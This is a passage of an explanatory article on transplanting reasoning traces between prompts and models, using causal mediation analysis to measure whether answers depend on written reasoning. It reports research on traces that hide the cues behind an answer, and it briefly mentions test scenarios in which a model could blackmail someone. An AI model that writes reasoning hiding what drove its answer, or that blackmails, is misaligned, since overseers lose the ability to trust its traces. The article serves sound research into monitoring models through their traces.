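# Transplanting reasoning traces to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning

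## What a transplanted reasoning trace is and why researchers use one

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives an answer. Researchers transplant a trace by taking it from the context where a model wrote it and placing it in another, as if the model had written it there. For example, they might insert the reasoning a model wrote about one question after a slightly different question, let the model answer, and check which question the answer fits. They do this to learn how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. People who monitor AI systems by reading their traces need to know this, because a trace that has no influence on the answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

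A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software draws one and appends it. Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before answering. This writing, called the reasoning trace, sits between special markers, and the answer follows the closing marker. The model therefore computes its answer from text that includes both the question and the trace. The trace can influence the answer, but the question alone may be enough to determine it, whatever the trace contains.

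The same mechanism lets a researcher write the beginning of the model's output and have the model continue from there. This works because the model receives one run of text, with no record of which tokens it produced and which came from someone else. Text supplied this way is called a prefill. The documentation from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise says that the response continues from where the prefill ends. A prefill placed between the reasoning markers replaces the model's own trace, and the model processes it roughly as its own earlier writing.

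Models respond differently to text they did not write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models process answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some from the other models. Every model predicted the next token with more certainty on its own text than on the other models' text. The effect was close to zero in models with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and largest in those with about 70 billion. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some recent models, when asked, can identify part of the inserted text as foreign, and that models often drift back to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion.

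### Reliance and disclosure

Most papers in this field ask whether traces are "faithful", but their definitions vary. On a common definition, an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. No one can yet fully observe that process in a large model, so experimenters test something narrower. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) separates tests of whether the answer depends on the trace (here called reliance) from tests of whether the trace reveals the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer (here called disclosure).

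Disclosure tests add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The experimenter keeps the cases in which the model switched to the cued answer and checks whether the trace mentions the cue. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions, and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Such rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

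A model's answer can depend on its trace even when the trace scores low on a disclosure test. Suppose the professor's remark tilts a model towards B, and the model writes an argument for B that doesn't mention the professor, then answers B because of that argument. The trace fails the disclosure test, though the answer depends on it completely. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports cases much like this. The study replaced each trace that had failed the disclosure test with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so those answers had depended on traces that never mentioned the cue. A trace can also mention the cue without affecting the answer, for example in a closing check of an answer that the model would have given anyway.

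Some findings that seem to conflict can all be right, because a model can rely on its trace even when the trace leaves out something that influenced its answer. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares a study of maths problems in 11 languages, which found that models rely more heavily on their traces outside English, with another study, which found that nearly all traces failed to mention misleading cues.

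Transplants test whether a model relies on its written reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), an early paper of this kind, accordingly defines faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer. A transplant can show that the trace affects the answer, but not that the trace describes everything that affected it.

### One transplant, step by step

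Paul and colleagues took a question from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, asking whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The trace they print describes Poseidon as the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan as the Roman god of fire and the forge, which supports the answer "no". They then had GPT-4 edit the question to change its correct answer. Neptune replaced Vulcan, and the new trace describes two sea gods with similar roles. In the transplant, the Neptune trace is placed after the Vulcan question. If the model now answers "yes", it has followed the trace, and if it answers "no", it has followed the question or its own knowledge of mythology.

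The model and prompt that produced the trace are the donor, and the model and prompt that receive it are the recipient. The donor and recipient can share a model and differ only in the prompt.

The experimenter next has to decide how the inserted trace ends. A closed trace includes the end-of-reasoning marker, so the recipient must answer at once. An open trace omits the marker, so the recipient may go on reasoning and has a chance to notice a problem and start again. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran both versions on the same traces, calling the closed version "force-answer" and the open version "free-generation". The closed version measures what the recipient can extract from the supplied text, while the open version measures how far that text steers the reasoning that follows. The choice affects how to interpret a null result, because a recipient that gives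 its usual answer after an open trace may have ignored the inserted text, or may have worked through it and corrected it.

Many closed traces end by stating the answer, which a recipient can simply copy. This answer leakage makes the recipient appear to have used the reasoning when it used only the last line. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) addressed this by having a separate model delete explicit statements of the answer from each trace before they inserted it.

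Researchers then sample many continuations. The software draws tokens at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a single run is weak evidence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) generated 100 continuations from each insertion point and recorded the distribution of answers. They also varied how much of the trace they inserted, starting with its first sentence and adding one sentence at a time, to see where the answers began to shift.

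The distribution means little without a baseline. Suppose a recipient chooses B in 75 of 100 runs after a transplanted trace that argues for B. The trace had almost no effect if the recipient chose B in 70 of 100 runs without it, but a large effect if it chose B in only 10. The answer the recipient tends to give without the transplant is its prior answer, and researchers measure reliance by how far the transplant moves the recipient away from that answer.

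Researchers can reasonably set up the baseline without a transplant in more than one way. Pal and colleagues used an empty trace, with nothing between the opening and closing markers, and also let each model write its own trace. The first baseline is the model with no written reasoning and the second is its ordinary behaviour, and the two can differ a good deal on hard problems.

The prior also varies with the task. Using its own reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest recipient that Cheng and colleagues tested, solved about 16% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and about 41% from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge. A correct answer after a transplanted trace is therefore better evidence on AIME than on MMLU-Pro that the trace helped.

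### Three kinds of donor

One of the three main ways to obtain a donor trace is to alter the question, as with Vulcan and Neptune, which produces sound reasoning about the wrong problem. An experimenter can then swap the question and the trace separately to measure how much the edit affects the answer through the trace (the indirect effect) and how much it affects the answer without passing through the trace (the direct effect).

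With a cue, the donor and recipient can have the same question. The model first answers with the professor's remark in the prompt. The experimenter then moves the resulting trace to a prompt without the remark, as Macar and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions. Any remaining shift towards the cued answer must have come through the trace, because the recipient's prompt doesn't contain the cue.

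The donor can also be another model working on the same question, so the prompt is identical but the models differ in skill and style. Pal and colleagues exchanged traces among five models, while Cheng and colleagues gave traces from stronger models to weaker ones so they could run the expensive model less often. This kind of study measures whether a model can use another model's reasoning, which is somewhat different from whether it uses its own.

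### From corrupted traces to borrowed ones

The method grew out of experiments that damaged a model's own trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks. Most traces were three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued reasoning from there. These tests correspond to what are now called closed and open traces, respectively.

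Reliance on the trace varied widely by task. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and that rewording it left accuracy about the same. The benefit of a trace therefore seemed to come from its content, not its length or exact wording, and a transplant carries that content from one context to another.

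Truncating a trace and corrupting it measure slightly different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that truncation tests whether the model needs its trace, while an injected error tests whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next. A model might do well without any trace and still be misled by a bad one. The results from Lanham and colleagues fit this, since mistakes changed answers more than truncation did on all eight tasks. Some of that gap may be chance, because the model samples fresh text in the mistake test but not in the truncation test.

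Results from hand-made errors can be hard to interpret, however. In one example from 2023, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The corrupted trace replaces 24% with 20% and reaches 6%, which is not among the options, and the model answers 4.67%. The trace clearly affected the answer. But the question still contained the correct figure, so if the model had answered 7.2%, no one could have told whether it had ignored the trace or noticed the mistake. Lanham and colleagues also judged the inserted mistakes plausible "at least 80% of the time", so up to a fifth of them may not have properly tested whether the model relied on its trace.

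Researchers don't have to invent an error when they use a donor trace. A model wrote the trace while trying to solve a problem, its steps agree with one another, and the whole trace leads to a different answer, whereas a corrupted trace has one bad sentence. A donor trace also has a clear meaning as a counterfactual, because the Neptune trace is what the model wrote when the question was about Neptune.

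Macar and colleagues offer some evidence that the origin of inserted text matters. In test scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that the model generated at that point in the trace had a much larger effect, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. But sentences that the same model had written in other contexts had about as little effect as the handwritten ones, so text evidently does not fit a new context just because the model wrote it. The experiment inserted only single sentences into the middle of an existing trace, and a long donor trace may behave differently.

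### Why most experiments use open-weight models

A transplant requires the donor's full trace and the ability to insert text into the recipient's. Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights has both, because they control all the text the model receives. Pal and colleagues used five such models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues used seven with at most 20 billion, and Macar and colleagues ran their cue transplants on one with 14 billion.

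Companies that sell access to the strongest closed models mostly withhold both. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and related models, the interface does not return the text of the reasoning. Developers get an encrypted item that they can pass back in later calls, but only within the same family of models. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an interface that returns a summary of the trace. A summary cannot replace a donor trace because it is a different text from the one that preceded the answer.

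Anthropic has gone further with its newest models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, anyone who sends an encrypted trace back to Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 must send it with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. Otherwise the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the trace removed and let the model answer without it. This rules out the step that defines a transplant. Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on the outputs of a stronger one. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's note, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support ordinary prefills either.

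When a closed model accepts a prefill only in the visible response, an imitation trace can serve as a partial substitute. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning off and wrote one at the start of the response. The model processes this text as part of its reply, which may not be how it treats a real trace. Paul and colleagues could include GPT-4 because its step-by-step reasoning was ordinary visible output. Nearly all of Lanham's co-authors worked at Anthropic, which suggests that company staff can run tests that outsiders can't.

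The published evidence therefore comes mostly from small and medium-sized models. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that, on most of their tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning. It is uncertain whether that pattern holds for reasoning models trained since then, but heavy reliance in a 14-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that a frontier model, whose trace outsiders cannot transplant, relies on its reasoning as heavily.

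## Direct and indirect effects when the question and the trace are swapped separately

Editing a question can change a model's answer indirectly, by changing the trace, or directly, without going through the trace. If a model reasons normally about Vulcan and then about Neptune, the edit acts in both ways at once, and a changed answer doesn't show which one mattered. With transplants, the researcher can test each effect separately by changing the question while keeping the trace fixed, or changing the trace while keeping the question fixed.

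Epidemiologists developed statistics for separating direct from indirect effects, for instance to estimate how much of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks passes through blood pressure. They call an intermediate variable like blood pressure a mediator. In a transplant, the question is the treatment, the trace is the mediator, and the answer is the outcome.

R(x′) is the trace a model would have written had its question been x′, and Y(x, R(x′)) is its answer to question x given that trace. If x and x′ are the same, this is an ordinary run, and if they differ, it is a transplant. Nabi and Shpitser interpret this notation the same way in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), a paper on discrimination in automated decisions.

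### Four combinations and three effects

Call the original question x₀ and the altered question x₁. Let Y equal 1 when the model gives the answer that is correct for the altered question, and 0 when it gives any other answer. The average of Y over many runs, written E[Y], is then the probability of the altered question's answer. Three comparisons matter:

- Total effect = E[Y(x₁, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))]
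- Natural direct effect = E[Y(x₁, R(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))]
- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(x₀, R(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, R(x₀))]

The total effect compares ordinary runs on the original and altered questions. To measure the direct effect, the researcher changes the question but keeps the traces the model writes for the original. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the original question but gives the model the traces it would have written for the altered one.

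In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) set out the problem of separating the two effects and called the direct effect "pure". Pearl kept their definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) but changed the name to "natural", the term that papers on reasoning traces have mostly adopted.

Here is an invented example. Each cell holds the probability that the model gives the altered question's answer.

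| | Trace written for the original question | Trace written for the altered question |
|---|---|---|
| **Original question** | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| **Altered question** | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The natural indirect effect is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so the altered question's trace has a large effect even when paired with the original question. The natural direct effect is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the model mostly doesn't move to the new answer when the researcher changes the question but keeps the original trace.

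### Why the two effects do not add up to the total

The direct and indirect effects come to 0.70, which is 0.15 short of the total. If the two changes simply added, the last cell would be 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.55 = 0.75, and it is 0.90. The difference is the interaction between question and trace:

0.90 − 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.15

The statistical methods paper *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the same contrast of four cells the mediated interaction. A model could show this interaction if, for example, it were more likely to follow a trace that agreed with the question.

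The four probabilities don't determine whether to attribute this 0.15 to the question or the trace. If the researcher changes the trace first, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, then to 0.90 when the question changes, so the trace contributes 0.55 and the question 0.30. If the question changes first, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and then to 0.90, so the question contributes 0.15 and the trace 0.70. The total effect is 0.85 in both cases, but the trace accounts for 65% of it in the first and 82% in the second.

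Published definitions differ here too. Pearl measures both effects from the original question, which gives 0.15 and 0.55 and leaves the interaction out of both. Nabi and Shpitser measure the indirect effect with the question already changed, which gives 0.70, and their two effects sum to the total. Two papers could therefore report a "natural indirect effect" of 0.55 and 0.70 from the same data. Readers can compare these figures only if both papers report all four cells.

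Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, the direct effect of going back from the altered question to the original while keeping the altered trace is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, so the total effect is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85. In a linear system, reversing a change exactly reverses its effect, so the total effect is simply the sum of the direct and indirect effects. There is no reason to expect answer probabilities to behave linearly, if only because they can't go above 1.

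The total effect can come entirely from the interaction between the question and the trace. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a textbook example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then fights the disease in combination with them. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without the activated proteins, and the indirect effect is zero because the proteins do nothing without the drug, yet the patient recovers. A model might similarly give the familiar answer to a famous riddle unless both the question and the trace contain the new twist. The cells might then be 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, with 0.90 where both contain the twist, and a researcher who measured only the natural indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the trace had no effect.

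The opposite case, in which either the altered question or the altered trace is enough to produce the new answer, is at least as easy to imagine. The cells might then be 0.05, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. Each effect is 0.85, so their sum is twice the total effect and the interaction is −0.85. For such a model, there is no good way to say what share of the effect goes through the trace, because either route alone would produce all of it.

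### Why the mixed cells are out of reach in a human study

Two of the four combinations of question and trace are ordinary runs. The other two pair the question from one run with the trace from the other, and such pairings are hard to observe in people.

In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To find the natural direct effect, a researcher would have to give each patient the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, the researcher would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on it. The researcher can't learn that amount without giving the patient the drug, and the patient then no longer belongs to the untreated group. Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing the treatment doesn't solve this, even in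 a crossover trial, where each participant receives both the treatment and the control at different times.

Statisticians can still estimate the mixed outcomes by adding assumptions. Pearl's approach requires the outcome under one treatment to be independent, in a particular sense, of the mediator under the other. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of Robins's work, calls this a "cross-world" independence. No randomized experiment can observe both quantities for the same person, so none can test this assumption.

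Most of the difficulty disappears with a language model. A transplant creates the mixed combination from two runs. The model's parameters are the same in both and it keeps no memory between them, so the first run can't change the second the way a course of treatment can change a patient.

Hidden common causes are also less of a problem here than in a study of aspirin, where a patient's general health may influence both how much he takes and whether he recovers. Once the trace is closed, the model's answer depends on the text in its context and on the random draw of the answer tokens, which the software makes afresh. Hidden features of the run that produced the trace can therefore affect the answer only through the words of the trace.

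Some human treatments can also be split into parts. Nabi and Shpitser use the example of smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. Suppose that smoke affects the mediator, lung cancer, and that nicotine affects general health by other routes. A nicotine patch would then create the mixed combination of a smoker's nicotine exposure and a non-smoker's smoke exposure. A transplant similarly splits the question into two copies. The model reads one when it writes the trace and the other when it answers, and the researcher can make them different.

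Researchers can also test something that human studies have to assume without testing. The assumption, which *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* calls composition, is that the outcome under a treatment stays the same if the mediator is set to the value it would have taken anyway under that treatment. For a model, the test is to put traces written for the original question back under that question and compare the answers with those of ordinary runs. If the answers differ, inserting the trace has an effect of its own, perhaps because the software split the pasted text into different tokens or because the researcher deleted a line that stated the answer. The 0.05 in the grid would then be the wrong baseline for the 0.60.

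A mixed combination of question and trace may never occur in normal use, and an implausible pairing can have effects of its own.

### Why one trace is not enough

A model writes a different trace each time it runs, so R(x₁) is a random quantity, and the mixed cells are averages over it:

E[Y(x₀, R(x₁))] = Σ E[Y | x₀, r] × P(r | x₁), summed over all possible traces r

The formula gives how often the recipient answers the original question with the altered answer, averaged over the traces the model might write for the altered question and weighted by how likely each trace is. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) similarly describes the natural direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while the mediator is still drawn at random from its usual distribution under the baseline.

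Suppose the 0.60 in the grid comes from two sorts of trace. Three quarters of the traces for the altered question contain a clear argument for its answer, and the recipient then gives that answer 75% of the time. The other quarter are rambling, and the recipient gives it 15% of the time. The average is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.60. A researcher who saved a single trace and sampled a thousand answers after it would get about 0.75 or about 0.15, and would report an indirect effect of 0.70 or 0.10. Sampling more answers from the same trace would not correct this error. With these figures, the typical error in estimating the cell is about 0.26 with a hundred answers from one trace, and about 0.05 with one answer from each of a hundred traces.

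Traces for a single prompt can differ a good deal in content. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces per question from small models whose prompts contained a professor's suggested answer. For one of the models, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor was close to 90%, far higher than the chance for a single trace. Their main disclosure tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one trace per question. An experiment that uses greedy decoding estimates the effect of that trace, which may not be typical of what the model writes.

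Repeated sampling can also average over the wrong text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into the reasoning of three open-weight models and drew 100 continuations for each of 50 queries, then counted how often the response contained an expected element. The 100 draws average over what the model writes after the hint. Because the researchers chose the hint, drawing more samples cannot show the effect of what the model would have written in its place.

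### Fixing the trace at a chosen text

The effect of a question when the researcher holds the trace at one chosen text r has its own name, the controlled direct effect:

Controlled direct effect at r = E[Y(x₁, r)] − E[Y(x₀, r)]

The text r can be anything, including a particular saved trace, a row of dots or nothing at all. Each choice has its own controlled direct effect, and these effects can differ widely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works for him only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because it is measured with his aspirin held at the amount he takes without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero.

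For reasoning traces, the natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects over the traces the model writes for the original question. The controlled effect is simpler to estimate because it needs one trace and two prompts, but it applies only to that trace.

The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. A researcher can isolate the question's direct effect on the answer by holding the trace fixed, which blocks the indirect route. The direct route can't be blocked this way because it has no intermediate variable to hold fixed. Pearl's solution was to keep the original question and change the trace to the one the altered question would have produced. This works only with that trace, so the indirect effect can be defined only as a "natural" effect.

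*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect only if treatment and mediator don't interact. If they do, the remainder has no meaningful causal interpretation, and it changes with the choice of r. Suppose that with an empty trace the model gives the altered answer to the altered question 70% of the time and to the original question 10% of the time. The controlled direct effect at the empty trace is 0.60, and subtracting it from the total effect of 0.85 leaves 0.25. But the indirect effect in the grid is 0.55 on one definition and 0.70 on the other.

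Research on the inner workings of neural networks uses "indirect effect" more loosely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) defines it as the change in a model's output when a researcher replaces a mediator's natural value with another value. That value can come from an input with a different answer, be an average over many inputs, or be zero. A paper that replaces a trace with dots and reports an indirect effect is using the term this way. Such a result shows that the trace matters to the answer, but it doesn't estimate how much of the effect of a particular edit to the question passes through the trace, because no edit to the question would have made the model write dots.

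### Why another model's trace gives a different quantity

Paul and colleagues reported a "natural indirect effect" for large models that received their own traces. When the traces came from GPT-4, as they did for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, they called the result a "controlled indirect effect". The second label does not fit Pearl's definitions. The effect is not controlled, because GPT-4's traces vary with the question and so are not held at a chosen value. It is not natural either, because the traces are not what the recipient would have written.

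Write G(x) for GPT-4's trace on question x. For a small recipient, the comparison is

E[Y(x₀, G(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, G(x₀))]

This is how much the recipient is affected by the change that the edit makes in GPT-4's reasoning. It could be larger than the indirect effect with the recipient's own traces, because GPT-4 reasons clearly where the small model would have rambled and never reached the altered answer. It could be smaller if the recipient relies less on text it didn't write. Paul and colleagues tested ChatGPT both ways. On StrategyQA, its indirect effect was 15.3 percentage points with its own traces and 2.6 with GPT-4's, but on a set of school mathematics problems the two effects were nearly equal.

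*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* offers a better name for the direct version of this quantity, the standardized direct effect. In a standardized direct effect, the mediator comes from a distribution that the researcher picks. The natural direct effect is the special case where that distribution is the subject's own under the baseline. Traces borrowed from a stronger model give a standardized effect, which is suitable for comparing many recipients on the same reasoning. Both terms of the comparison should use traces from the same donor. If the baseline were the recipient's own trace for the original question, the difference would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of changing which model wrote the trace.

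### What each kind of donor can estimate

| Donor of the trace | Recipient's prompt | What the change from the recipient's ordinary run estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, altered question | Original question | Natural indirect effect of the edit |
| Same model, original question | Altered question | Natural direct effect of the edit |
| Same model, prompt with a cue | Same question without the cue | Natural indirect effect of the cue |
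| Same model, prompt without the cue | Same question with the cue | Natural direct effect of the cue |
| Another model, same question | Same question | Effect of a change of author |
| Text chosen by the researcher | Any | Effect of that text |

When another model supplies a trace for the same question, there is no effect of changing the question to split into direct and indirect parts. The researcher can instead vary which model writes the trace and which model answers, and test every combination. The difference between a weak model's ordinary answers and its answers after a strong model's trace then measures the part of the gain from switching models that passes through the written reasoning.

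The estimate also depends on which answers the researcher counts. The grid above counts answers that match the altered question. Paul and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy on the original question fell when the model received the foreign trace. On a yes-or-no question the two measures are equivalent, because a model that stops answering "no" must answer "yes". In an arithmetic problem, a model confused by the foreign trace may give a third number that neither the question nor the trace supports. Its accuracy then falls and the indirect effect rises, even though the model has not followed the trace.

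Finally, the direct effect of the question excludes influence through written reasoning only when the transplanted trace is closed. After an open trace, the model continues reasoning with its own question in view, and the question can influence the answer through this new text. A direct effect of 0.15 might then come entirely from reasoning that the model wrote after the transplant, even though it bypasses the inserted text.

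## Reasoning written for an altered question

Paul and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind on twelve language models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable. Those models are now old, and the newest experiments use models from 2026, but later groups have kept the basic design. Some leave the trace open so that the recipient model can add objections, and others edit the supporting evidence instead of the question.

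### Making the altered questions

Paul and colleagues used 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 175 questions about cause and effect from Causal Understanding. For StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, they had GPT-4 make the edits, giving it each question, its correct answer and a few examples. Because models can be sensitive to wording, they chose the instruction for each edit at random from several with the same meaning. They then checked the edits by hand and discarded the invalid and poor ones. For GSM8K, they used a program to replace the numbers in each problem.

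These edits produce different kinds of mismatch. The Neptune trace discusses the wrong god when it follows the Vulcan question, but its comparison is sound and its statements are true. A trace with different numbers contradicts a mathematics problem line by line, and the recipient model can check every figure.

Some traces seem to have been written for the original question, but with false facts. One question in the paper's appendix is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. In its "counterfactual" trace, the party is registered in the USA and people in England are entitled to vote there. A model that still answers "no" may be using correct facts from its training. GPT-4 and ChatGPT did answer "no", while LLaMA-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, switched to "yes". On another printed example, about whether an albatross could fly from Bucharest to New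 York without a rest, GPT-4 and ChatGPT switched their answers and LLaMA-3-70B did not. It is unclear how many of the traces behind the main results were like this.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on altered traces

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The indirect effects are falls in accuracy on the original question, in percentage points.

| | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Causal Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
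| ChatGPT, ordinary accuracy | 69.2 | 70.1 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, indirect effect with its own traces | 15.3 | 56.3 | 21.1 |
| ChatGPT, indirect effect with GPT-4's traces | 2.6 | 57.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4, ordinary accuracy | 93.5 | 81.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4, indirect effect with its own traces | 40.0 | 21.0 | 29.1 |

Paul and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 reasons over its written steps better than ChatGPT on StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, and worse on mathematics. But most of the gap on StrategyQA may come from GPT-4's higher accuracy. A model that always follows the trace gives the original answer to a yes-or-no question only when the trace written for the altered question is wrong. If each model's traces were as accurate on the altered questions as on the originals, complete reliance would cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 69.2% to 30.8%, a fall of 38.4 points, and GPT-4's from 93.5% to 6.5%, a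 fall of 87 points. The measured falls were about 40% of that maximum for ChatGPT and 46% for GPT-4, a small difference.

The gap on GSM8K doesn't disappear in this way. A model that follows a trace with the wrong numbers gets the wrong answer nearly every time, so the largest possible fall is roughly the model's whole accuracy. ChatGPT lost 80% of its accuracy and GPT-4 lost 26%. Paul and colleagues examined the outputs and found that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones. Its smaller loss therefore came from fresh reasoning after the transplant. GPT-4 had evidently processed the foreign steps, since it rejected them, but the size of the loss can't distinguish correcting the steps from ignoring them. Whether such a correction counts against a model's faithfulness is a separate question.

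Replacing ChatGPT's own traces with GPT-4's reduced ChatGPT's indirect effect on Causal Understanding almost as much as on StrategyQA. Little else differed between the runs, since ChatGPT answered without worked examples in both and the scoring rule was the same. But the baseline also used GPT-4's traces, and Paul and colleagues do not report ChatGPT's accuracy in that baseline.

Human checkers judged 94% of GPT-4's StrategyQA traces correct. If ChatGPT had taken its answers from those traces, its accuracy would have been about 94% with the original traces and very low with the altered ones. Its accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so ChatGPT seems to have answered mostly from facts it already knew. It couldn't do that in arithmetic, where it followed GPT-4's steps as readily as its own.

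Borrowed traces can produce a larger effect than a model's own. LLaMA-2-70B's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 12.1 points with its own traces and 24.1 with GPT-4's. Paul and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's failure to write coherent steps without examples.

### Accuracy loss and adoption of the donor's answer

A fall in accuracy is an imperfect measure of how often a model follows a transplanted trace. Paul and colleagues write that GPT-4 changes its answer only 30% of the time when it receives counterfactual traces, but 30 is the average of its three indirect effects, which measure changes in accuracy. If a transplanted trace turns 40 answers in 100 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 30 points, although at least 50 answers have changed. In arithmetic, a wrong answer may also differ from the one the transplanted trace leads to.

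The measure also depends on how accurate the model is to begin with. LLaMA-3-70B had an indirect effect of 66.9 points on two-step GSM8K problems and none on seven-step problems. ChatGPT's effect fell from 65.6 to 25 over the same range. These drops may mean that models are less faithful over longer reasoning, as Paul and colleagues inferred, but a model that fails every seven-step problem would also score zero, whether or not it relied on the trace.

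In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied prefills, instead define the indirect effect as the share of answers that change in any way when a counterfactual trace replaces the model's own. This measure doesn't depend on accuracy, but the models sampled their answers at random, so some would have changed even with the same trace. The measure also still doesn't show which answer the model moved to.

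Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, count the two possibilities separately. They kept each question the same but edited the paragraphs needed to answer it, replacing the answer throughout with another of the same type, such as a different birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. They kept a pair of original and edited paragraphs only if a separate model reached the intended answer from each version. This left 683 pairs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on two paragraphs, and 417 from MuSiQue, a harder set.

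Each recipient wrote one trace from the original evidence and one from the edited evidence. Li and colleagues then tested all four combinations of evidence and trace. In HotpotQA cases where the evidence conflicted with a closed trace, answers from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, matched the trace 72.2% of the time, the evidence 14.1%, and neither 13.7%.

Those figures allow a check on the older scoring rule. Qwen3-14B was right in 87.1% of cases when trace and evidence agreed, so its accuracy fell by 73.0 points when they conflicted, while 72.2% of its answers followed the trace. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accuracy fell by 72.7 points and 69.4% of answers followed the trace. Accuracy loss was therefore a good proxy for adoption in this test. But the answers were short names and facts, and Li and colleagues kept only pairs in which each trace stated its own answer, so a recipient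 could get the donor's answer by copying it. The two measures could differ more in arithmetic, or with traces that break off before a conclusion.

Li and colleagues also found that the direction of the swap matters. With gpt-oss-20b, answers followed the trace in 77.1% of conflicts when the trace stated the original, true answer and in 61.7% when it stated the invented one. Knowledge from training probably explains part of this difference, though some edited paragraphs may still have hinted at the true answer. Putting an altered trace under an original question, as in the Vulcan example, therefore tests whether the model follows the trace when its prior knowledge favors a different answer. Running the reverse swap as well can show how much that prior knowledge affects the result.

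*Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of structured intermediate steps, reports that models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, which prior knowledge doesn't obviously explain. One possible reason is a selection effect, since an experimenter can correct a step only where the model has gone wrong, and in those cases the model's prior answer may be wrong as well.

### Training a model to follow altered traces

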